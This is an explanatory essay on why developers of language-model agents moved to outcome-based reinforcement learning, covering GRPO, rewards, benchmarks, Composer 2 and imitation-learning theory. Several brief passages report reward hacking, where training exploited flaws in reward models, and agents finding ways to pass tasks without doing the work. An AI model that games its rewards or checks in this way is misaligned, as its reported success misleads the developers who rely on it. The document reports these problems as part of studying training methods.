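# The shift to reinforcement learning in training language-model agents since 2024

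## How a language model is made into an agent

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading the results, until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. Early agents were mostly general-purpose models with careful prompts, sometimes with extra training on examples of tasks done well, and they were unreliable over long tasks. Since 2024 the developers of coding agents, and of agents that operate a computer screen, have added a training stage called outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts whole tasks, a program or a judging model checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make successful attempts more likely.

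Developers may have shifted to reinforcement learning because capable agents need it, or because it was convenient, even though other methods would also work. Deciding between these explanations requires some detail about what each kind of training does to a model.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder, or a final message with no tool call, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can take hundreds of tool calls, and each makes the prompt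 longer, so the prompt can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Before that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

Turning a language model into an agent doesn't take much code. The *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes an agent with a core of about 100 lines that scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, when it uses a strong model.

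OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a bug report about Django, a Python web framework. Django's login function was querying the database even when nobody had supplied a username. An agent might begin by searching the repository for the function's name, which returns a file path. It then opens the file, adds a check that returns early if the username or password is missing, and runs the project's login tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, corrects its edit, runs the tests again and submits the change.

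A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including every action and observation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, writes each action as a sample from π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁). Here x is the task, the a's are the earlier actions, the y's are the tools' responses, and π, the "policy", is the language model. The model's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so a wrong edit at step three changes what it reads at step four, and errors can accumulate over a long task. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loop to define a class of systems that make most of their progress by running terminal commands and reading the text output.

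### Prompts, examples and practice

A developer can improve an agent without changing the model by rewriting the instructions, adding a search tool, or having the harness run the tests after every edit. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, attributes many leading terminal agents' scores to this kind of engineering. It adds that a good harness often suits only one model, and predicts that the gains will shrink as models improve.

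Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer collects trajectories of tasks and trains the model to reproduce them token by token, which is why people also call it imitation. Pi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 3.4% to 27.4%. They tested both versions in the same harness, so the gain came from the weights. Trajectories are in short supply because people's working sessions are hard to record, and generating trajectories with another model means setting up a fresh environment for every task and paying for many turns of text.

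Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on tasks. It requires an environment that the developer can reset after each attempt, such as a code repository in a container, and a verifier, which is the program, test suite or judging model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It does not require worked solutions, which are often far harder to write than checks. Even for their supervised data, Pi and colleagues had a language model write tests for the tasks it invented but no reference solutions, because correct solutions are too hard to produce without human checking.

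Developers can combine all of these methods. Cursor further pretrained Composer 2 on code, briefly fine-tuned it with supervised learning, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in the same harness its customers use.

### Two objectives side by side

Write hₜ for everything in the model's context before action t, τ for a trajectory, and E for an average. R(τ) is the reward for a trajectory, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Then the two kinds of training have these aims:

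Supervised fine-tuning: maximise E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ], over trajectories from a fixed set of examples.

Reinforcement learning: maximise E[ R(τ) ], over trajectories that π itself produces.

The supervised formula does not include the result of the task. Training raises the probability of every token in the example, including those in unnecessary steps, and the optimum is to copy the example faithfully. The reinforcement formula has no example to copy and gives equal reward to every solution that passes the test, including solutions that no person or teacher model has demonstrated. The current version of the model also generates the training data, so the data change as training proceeds. This is called on-policy learning.

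There is an obvious obstacle. Training a neural network means following a gradient, and a test suite that returns "pass" or "fail" has no gradient to follow. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity:

∇E[ R(τ) ] = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient, and the developer does not need a mathematical description of an environment such as a compiler or a website. In practice, developers mask the environment's text when they compute the gradient. *CriticSearch* (2025), a paper on agents that use a search engine, masks the text that the search engine returned, so gradients pass only through the model's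 own reasoning, queries and answers.

The right-hand side of the identity is the supervised gradient multiplied by a weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this common form to compare several training methods, which differ in where the trajectories come from and how much weight each trajectory gets.

| Method | Source of the trajectories | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
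| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed set of chosen examples | 1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model as it was before this training | 1 after a success, 0 after a failure |
| Online rejection fine-tuning | The current model | 1 after a success, 0 after a failure |
| GRPO (a reinforcement method) | The current model, in groups | Positive above the group's average, negative below it |

Reinforcement learning can be seen as adding two separable things to imitation, fresh attempts from the current model and a negative weight on failures. *DeepSeekMath* tested both on mathematics problems with a small model of 1.3 billion parameters. Online rejection fine-tuning matched the offline version early in training and clearly outperformed it later, once the current model had drifted from its starting point. GRPO did better still, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative weight, because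 GRPO took its scores from a learned reward model while the rejection methods only checked the answer. The problems also required a single written answer each, not a long chain of tool calls.

### Eight attempts at one task

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The established method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same task as its estimate.

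Suppose the model attempts the Django bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each passing attempt +0.75 and each failing attempt −0.25. These numbers are called "advantages", and each applies to every token the model wrote in that attempt. The update makes the two passing attempts more probable and the six failing ones less probable, with the same total weight in both directions (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25). The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest.

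Giving every action in an attempt the same credit is crude. A passing attempt may contain three useless searches, which earn +0.75 along with the fix, and a failing attempt may have found the right file, a step that is penalized with the rest. Helpful actions turn up more often in passing attempts only over many groups. Longer attempts make the problem worse. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in LLM and Agentic Training*, calculate that the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of steps if the steps are independent, and up to the square of that number if they are strongly correlated, as the tokens of one trajectory tend to be.

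The original formula also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58. Cursor dropped this step for Composer 2 because it can magnify trivial differences. If eight attempts all pass, but four earn a reward of 1.00 and four earn 1.01 for slightly tidier code, each reward differs from the mean by only 0.005. The standard deviation is also 0.005, so the division turns these differences into +1 and −1. The small difference in style then carries about as much weight as the difference between fixing the bug and failing to.

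GRPO has two further ways to keep the model from changing too abruptly. It clips the update once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, so a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. It also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University among others, raises the upper clipping limit so that the probability of rare tokens can increase more, and removes the drift penalty.

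If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 (1 − 1 or 0 − 0) and the rewards supply no gradient. *DAPO* therefore discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both passes and failures. In its experiments on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, adding this rule to several other changes raised the score from 42 to 50. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to search agents with pass-or-fail rewards.

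The filter increases the number of attempts needed for training. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of attempts before a task yields at least one pass and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the model's chance of success. That is three attempts at a success rate of 50%, a little over four at 25%, and about a hundred at 1%. With fixed groups of eight, about 92% of groups at the 1% rate would contain no success. Training of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Guo and Zhang recommend supervised fine-tuning as a warm-up for this reason, so in many real systems imitation comes first and reinforcement learning builds on it.

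### Kinds of reward

The Django example used an outcome reward, which is a single score for the final result. A process reward scores each step. In the version in *DeepSeekMath*, a separate model grades every step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades from that point on. A useless search can then get a low score even if the attempt passes. Process rewards did better than outcome rewards on the paper's mathematics problems, but they require a way to judge each step, and Guo and Zhang warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can narrow the range of solutions the model explores.

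A reward can also come from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and its prediction becomes the score. Chatbot developers have used this method to make answers more helpful and polite. Unlike a test suite, which checks whether code runs correctly, this method measures how good a response seems to a judge.

DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train its reasoning model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics and programming, it used rules that compared the final answer with the known one, or compiled the program and ran it against test cases. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit their flaws, a problem known as reward hacking. For general requests, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using another language model instead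 of human judges. Even then, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

The rewards used to train commercial coding agents are mainly outcome-based, but seldom entirely so. Cursor, for example, scores Composer 2 on correctness, concise code and sound engineering practice, and penalizes it for needless length and for creating to-do items that it leaves unfinished.

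### Four benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real GitHub issues in Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests, which check that the change fixes the issue and doesn't break anything else. The SWE-bench project, which maintains the benchmark, also runs every model in the same minimal harness, with only a command line, so that users can compare models without differences between harnesses affecting the results.

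In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model the company examined could also reproduce the original fix, or verbatim details of the problem, for at least some tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for the Django bug when given a snippet of the description. High scores can therefore reflect memory as well as skill. This is less of a problem when comparing two training methods that start from the same model, because both begin with the same exposure to the tasks.

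Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 hand-made command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system, each in its own container with a test suite. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as having 750 tasks across nine simulated everyday applications, including email, payments and music. The agent writes code to operate the applications, and a program checks the final state of the database.

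*OSWorld* (2024) tests agents on 369 tasks in real operating systems. The agent works by mouse and keyboard, and scripts check the results. Scores need a version label because the benchmark has more than one version. XLANG Lab, which maintains it, addressed more than 300 issues in a revision called OSWorld-Verified. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes a separate, harder successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

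### What "necessary" could mean

Reinforcement learning is necessary in principle if no other method could produce an agent of the given ability, and necessary in practice if no other known method could do so at a feasible cost. On a rival view, several methods would work, and developers chose reinforcement learning for convenience.

A single agent as able as those trained with reinforcement learning, but made without it, would show that reinforcement learning is not necessary in principle. The counterexample would also have to exclude reinforcement learning from the training of any model that supplied its data. A developer can fine-tune a second model on the recorded trajectories of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and the second model may perform nearly as well without any reinforcement learning of its own. This leaves open whether anyone could have built the first agent without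 reinforcement learning. Support for necessity in principle would require a theoretical argument that the alternatives fail whatever the data and computing power, since no experiment can rule out methods that nobody has tried.

Whether reinforcement learning is necessary in practice depends heavily on whether the model has a better teacher to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitating human examples limits how good a model can become. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger one to copy, and expert demonstrations of long tasks are slow and expensive to collect. A fair test would compare the methods using the same starting model, tasks and computing budget. There would be strong evidence for reinforcement learning if it kept improving after imitation and rejection fine-tuning levelled off. The case for it would be weaker if those methods kept pace or a better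 harness closed the gap.

If the convenience reading is right, reinforcement learning should have only a small advantage over other methods in fair comparisons, and those methods should also produce capable agents. The reading would also gain support if reinforcement learning mostly repaired damage from an earlier training stage. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. They trained Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, on a card game and tested it with altered rules. Accuracy peaked at 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning, fell to 9.0% by the end of it, and recovered to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. Stopping fine-tuning at the peak would have given slightly higher accuracy than continuing through both stages. But the task was arithmetic with four playing cards, so the result is weak evidence about a coding job with a hundred tool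 calls.

Rejection fine-tuning is hard to classify as either supervised or reinforcement learning, because it trains a model on its own attempts and relies on a verifier to filter them. *DeepSeekMath* classes it, and even plain supervised fine-tuning, as simplified reinforcement learning. That classification makes the claim that agents need reinforcement learning true almost by definition. If rejection fine-tuning counts as a supervised method, the claim depends on whether an agent needs fresh attempts and a penalty on failures or can learn enough from a filtered set of its successes.

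Leading developers would all use reinforcement learning if it were indispensable, but also if it were merely the cheapest method, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is necessary. Their accounts of what they tried first and why they moved on are more informative.

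## What developers did and the reasons they gave

### Prompted agents

Developers began with prompting, and at first it worked better than training. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced a loop that many later agents copied, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes its next thought. They used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights, and included one to six human-written examples in the prompt. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Other researchers had trained agents for these two tests with imitation and reinforcement learning, using between a thousand and a hundred thousand tasks. The prompted model beat those agents by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop.

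On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles, a model prompted with ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. It also struggled to recover from searches that returned nothing useful, which accounted for 23% of the failures Yao and colleagues examined by hand. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the method's success on tasks like ALFWorld to prompt examples that closely resembled the task, and found that changing as little as a synonym in those examples could lower its performance.

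Coding agents followed in 2024. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for a language model, including a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors. The agent solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench, up from 3.8% for the previous best system, which could not interact with the code. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, the same model solved 18% with the new commands and 11% with an ordinary command line.

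Yang and colleagues also recorded how the agent's errors accumulated. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of attempts. When the agent began an edit, it had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed try the chance fell to 57.2%. Of the unsolved Lite tasks, 23.4% failed because of repeated failed edits, and about half because the agent's fix was wrong or too narrow. Successful attempts took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

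Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, responded to such failures by having the harness follow a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose them. The harness prompts the model to identify suspicious files, then classes and functions inside them, then lines to edit. The model writes several candidate patches and some tests that reproduce the bug, and the harness runs these and the project's existing tests to pick a patch. This solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at $0.70 per task. Xia and colleagues argued that agents misuse tools, lose their way over attempts of 30 or 40 turns, and are bad at noticing misleading information, so one wrong step can spoil every later decision. OpenAI adopted the pipeline to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

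In mid-2024, the best open system for fixing bugs followed a fixed sequence of steps and was not an agent. A fixed sequence suits bug fixing because the steps are nearly always the same, but it doesn't work for a task whose steps nobody has laid out.

### Training on a stronger model's attempts

Some researchers blamed the models more than the prompts. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, pointed out that developers had not built language models to act as agents, and that a few examples in a prompt could teach them only a limited amount. They had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions with a search tool, kept 500 successful trajectories and fine-tuned other models on them. Fine-tuning raised the share of exactly correct answers from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and from 31.4% to 39.2% for GPT-3.5. Both still scored below GPT-4, which reached 42% with the same style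 of prompting.

Imitation also helped models recover from bad search results. When the search tool returned random results half the time, the prompted GPT-3.5's score fell from 31.4% to 22.6%, but the fine-tuned version's only fell from 39.2% to 37.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training trajectories already showed GPT-4 dealing with useless searches. A model can evidently learn some error recovery by copying, provided the teacher makes and recovers from similar errors. But these were short question-answering tasks, and the training hardly carried over to questions in other formats.

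Developers of coding agents were short of environments to train them in. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced the first training environment that combined real GitHub issues with installed dependencies and working tests. Its developers used it for rejection fine-tuning and to train models that judge whether an attempt succeeded. *R2E-Gym* (2025) had 4,578 environments in its training set. Its developers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in them, kept 3,321 successful trajectories and fine-tuned open Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on those trajectories.

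Those trajectories came from only 2,048 of the environments, which left the student with no examples to imitate for more than half of the tasks. Reinforcement learning could in principle use those tasks if the student solved them occasionally. The existing environments also made the switch easier, because a working test suite can score a student's attempts as easily as it can filter a teacher's.

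### OpenAI's case for end-to-end training

OpenAI argued publicly for reinforcement learning when it announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails. Prompted agents had lacked these abilities, although the announcement was about exams and programming contests, not long tasks with tools. OpenAI's other reason was that the method scaled, since accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose steadily as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning and as it gave the model more time to reason.

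On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% and GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI did not publish the score of a model fine-tuned on good chains of reasoning, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gap such fine-tuning would have closed.

In February 2025, OpenAI applied the same methods to deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. It was the company's second agent, after one that operates a screen. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes "end-to-end reinforcement learning" on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, through which the model learned to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. Some tasks had known answers, and others had only a rubric, a list of criteria for a good report. According to the system card, another reasoning model graded the responses against the known answer or the rubric.

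On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, o1 scored 9.1% and deep research scored 26.6%. But deep research could browse the web and run Python code during the test, so the difference reflects the tools as well as the training.

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the project, explained their reasoning three weeks after the launch in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had previously worked at a startup that built agents as graphs, in which people fixed the order of the steps and a language model made decisions at certain points. He said these agents were quick to prototype but failed in real use because nobody could foresee every situation. The models also made poor decisions because they hadn't been trained to make decisions of that kind. Fulford added that a researcher often has to change strategy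 after reading something on a page, and she thought no script could be as flexible as a trained model. Tobin's general principle was "you get what you optimize for", meaning that training a model directly on the desired outcome works better than combining models that learned something else.

Most of this is an argument against hand-written control. It would apply equally to an agent fine-tuned on good research trajectories, which would also have been trained to make the relevant decisions. Only the point about optimizing directly for the outcome favours reinforcement learning over imitation, and neither Fulford nor Tobin described an experiment that tested it. They also limited their claim. Fulford said that a fixed workflow makes sense for predictable tasks, and Tobin would put firm rules, such as a ban on touching a database, in ordinary code.

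Tobin also explained why reinforcement learning had become useful only recently. Researchers had tried it in 2015 and 2016 on models with little prior knowledge, but by 2025 they could start from models that already did most things reasonably well after vast pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. His explanation fits the early results on ALFWorld and WebShop, where a prompted model with broad knowledge beat narrower trained ones.

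The next product was a coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presents codex-1, a version of the reasoning model o3 that the company trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. OpenAI wanted the model to write code that resembled what people write and would accept in review, follow instructions precisely, and rerun tests until they passed. It reported that codex-1 produced cleaner patches than o3. Because o3 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, the comparison shows the value of training on coding tasks but does not test whether another kind of training would have done as well.

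### Invented tasks at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Chinese developers describe their training in more detail. According to Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the company first trained its web research agent on large numbers of agent trajectories. It then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the general pattern of acting as an agent, followed by reinforcement learning, which "pushes the limits" of performance. Alibaba relied on synthetic data throughout. The report says live environments are difficult to use because they keep changing during training and every call to an outside service costs money.

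Alibaba can also use the agent from one round of training to generate better data for the next, so the contributions of imitation and reinforcement learning are hard to separate.

DeepSeek came closer to a controlled comparison in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The company generated a large set of agent tasks and first checked that they were hard enough. An earlier version of its own model solved 12% of them, and the best closed models from other companies solved at most 62%, so even a developer with full access to the best of those models would have had no ready demonstration for many of the tasks.

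The company then took the version of V3.2 that had been through supervised fine-tuning only and trained it with reinforcement learning on these invented tasks. It switched off the model's long reasoning and left out all other reinforcement learning data, so that neither could explain the result. Scores rose substantially on three outside tests of tool use, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, so practice on the invented tasks carried over to tasks that DeepSeek had not designed. However, the baseline was the model before this extra training. Another round of supervised fine-tuning, on successful attempts at the same tasks, might have produced part of the gain, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not report that comparison.

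Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, works in a similar way. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and two other Chinese models all describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents. None of these developers released the data or described in detail how they made it, so outsiders cannot rerun the training with a different method.

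By September 2026, DeepSeek relied largely on agents to produce tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which one agent sets up the container, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task. Another then checks their trajectories for factual errors, mismatches between the tests and the task description, and ways to pass without doing the work.

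DeepSeek's staff also submit cases in which the model failed them, and the system rebuilds the tools, conversation and conditions of each failure so that the model can practise on that weakness. This is a practical attraction of reinforcement learning, because a record of a failed session contains no correct behaviour to copy but can become training material once developers can replay the situation and recognise success. Developers could also use the rebuilt situation to collect successful attempts for fine-tuning, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* does not compare the two uses.

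### Composer 2, step by step

Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, has one of the fullest public accounts of how a company trained a commercial coding agent. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. It also considered DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, an open model from Zhipu AI. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than Kimi K2.5 on two of Cursor's three tests, predicting Cursor's private code and keeping track of a file through many edits. Kimi K2.5 did better on the third, factual knowledge about coding, where it scored 83% to DeepSeek's 69%, and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says Cursor deliberately ignored the candidates' scores as agents because reinforcement learning can drastically change those abilities.

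Cursor then continued pretraining the model, teaching it to predict the next token in a large collection made up mostly of code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. Cursor then extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B to test whether continued pretraining helped the later reinforcement learning. It made three versions with increasing amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better, as measured by lower loss, earned more reward after the same number of steps. Rush concludes from this in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary on the company's website, that better base knowledge reliably makes a better agent. One possible reason is that a model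 that knows more produces fewer groups in which every attempt fails. The result supports Tobin's view that reinforcement learning builds on what the model already knows, though three versions of one model are a small sample.

Cursor then trained the model in a copy of its own product, using an adaptation of GRPO. The model never trained on the same task twice, and harder tasks became more frequent as training went on. Cursor removed GRPO's division by the length of an attempt. With that division, the penalty on each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is a tenth as large as in a failed attempt of 1,000, so training does less to discourage long, rambling failures.

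Long attempts also make on-policy learning harder, because training may have moved on to a newer version of the model by the time an agent finishes a task. Cursor limits this mismatch by sending out new weights after every training step and loading them even into attempts still under way, so the later part of an attempt comes from a newer version than the beginning.

When a task is too long for the context window, Composer 2 summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. One attempt can therefore contain several stretches of work joined by summaries, and the final reward applies to every token in the chain. If an agent summarises twice and then passes the tests with an advantage of +0.75, both summaries receive +0.75, as does the code. If a summary leaves out the name of the failing test and the attempt goes wrong as a result, the summary shares the negative advantage. Over many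 attempts, summaries that keep the useful details become more likely, although nobody has defined or labelled a good summary. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says this method consistently reduced errors compared with a separate, prompted summary, and used far fewer tokens. The comparison again did not include fine-tuning on examples of good summaries.

The reward also includes a penalty for effort:

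C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q control the shape of the curve. The penalty grows with x, but more and more slowly, since its slope is (1 + kx)^(−q). For example, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty rises by 1 per unit of effort at the start, by 0.5 when x is 3 and by only 0.1 when x is 99. A few unnecessary searches therefore raise the penalty noticeably on a quick fix but hardly at all on a task with hundreds of tool calls. One result was that the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

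Cursor also had to watch for unwanted behaviour that the model learned during training. At one point the model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The company occasionally added new rewards to correct habits like these. It still had to specify good behaviour while optimizing for the outcome, but it did some of that work by adjusting the reward instead of writing examples.

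During training, Cursor tracked both the average score and the best-of-K score, which counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. Both rose on tasks outside the training set. Rush reads this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions instead of favouring ones it already had. Researchers disagree on this question, and the result doesn't settle it, because best-of-K also rises when a rare solution becomes more common. If the chance of success on a task grows from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from about 8% to 57%, even if the model has learned no new solution.

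These are the final scores in Cursor's harness, with Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K2.5 in brackets. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the SWE-bench format to several programming languages, and CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.9 |
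| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |

The size of the improvement depends very much on the test. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 and came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it beat Kimi K2.5 by nearly nine points in Cursor's harness, but by less than one point when compared with the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. Part of the nine-point gain may therefore come from familiarity with Cursor's tools. CursorBench is also the test that most closely resembles Composer 2's training, though its problems differ from those in the public benchmarks. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual, and its requests are much shorter and vaguer.

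The scores also do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To make Composer 2, Cursor first put Kimi K2.5 through continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and it did not publish benchmark scores for the model between those stages and reinforcement learning. Moonshot had probably also trained Kimi K2.5 as an agent with some reinforcement learning, as it had Kimi K2. If so, Kimi K2.5's scores already reflect some of that training.

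Cursor moved slightly back towards teaching by example with its next model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and added written feedback to the rewards. After a wrong tool call, Cursor inserted a hint about better options into the model's context and trained the model on the correct output. The hint identifies the mistake, whereas a failed test at the end of a long attempt penalises every step alike.

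### How much agreement between developers can prove

Developers with different products, in different countries, have adopted reinforcement learning and kept spending money on it from one version to the next. That is good evidence that it works and is worth the cost, but they did not decide independently. Cursor started with Moonshot's weights and adapted an algorithm from DeepSeek. OpenAI's chart of o1's rising accuracy gave every competitor a reason to follow without testing the alternatives first. And once a company has built the environments and training software, another run of reinforcement learning may be easier than developing a different method, even one that would work equally well.

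None of these developers has published a run that fine-tuned the model on its own successes, using the same tasks and computing power as the reinforcement learning run. If they have made such runs in private, outsiders cannot know whether the simpler method failed badly or came close and was rejected as less convenient. Cursor does report some disappointing results. For instance, it tried ignoring attempts that ran over the length limit and saw no benefit at small scale, but that experiment compared two versions of reinforcement learning.

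## What theory says about imitation and trial and error

The developers' accounts do not establish how far imitation alone could have taken their agents. Theorists have proved what imitation and trial and error can each achieve under stated assumptions, and many of their arguments start from how errors add up over a long task.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. It has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task and about a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task. If the agent instead notices and repairs two thirds of its errors, only one step in 300 leaves an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 72%. An agent that never repaired its errors would need to get each step right 99.67% of the time to do as well.

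This calculation assumes that every step has a 1% chance of error, regardless of the task or what has happened so far. Real tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98.1% reliable on the other half, the average is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. Errors also make further errors more likely, as happened with SWE-agent's failed edits. The 37% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real agent, though it shows why error recovery matters in long tasks.

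### Drift

Errors can compound in imitation learning because the training examples show situations that a competent expert gets into. Such an expert seldom opens the wrong file and edits it for ten steps. A model that does this is soon working from a history unlike anything in its training data, which makes it more likely to go wrong again.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the student chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert visits. Then:

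student's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

The student could first depart from the expert at any of T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each, and one departure can lead to mistakes at up to T steps. The student therefore makes at most εT² extra mistakes on average. If ε is 0.0001, that is at most one extra mistake in a 100-step task and at most four in a 200-step task. If errors did not spread, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.02. Some problems reach the quadratic limit, but only because the student never recovers after its first error.

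Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first learns by ordinary imitation. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the student reached with the action the expert would take there. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the student on the full dataset, and repeats the cycle. If a student working on the Django bug had opened the wrong file, the expert might label that situation with a new search for the login function.

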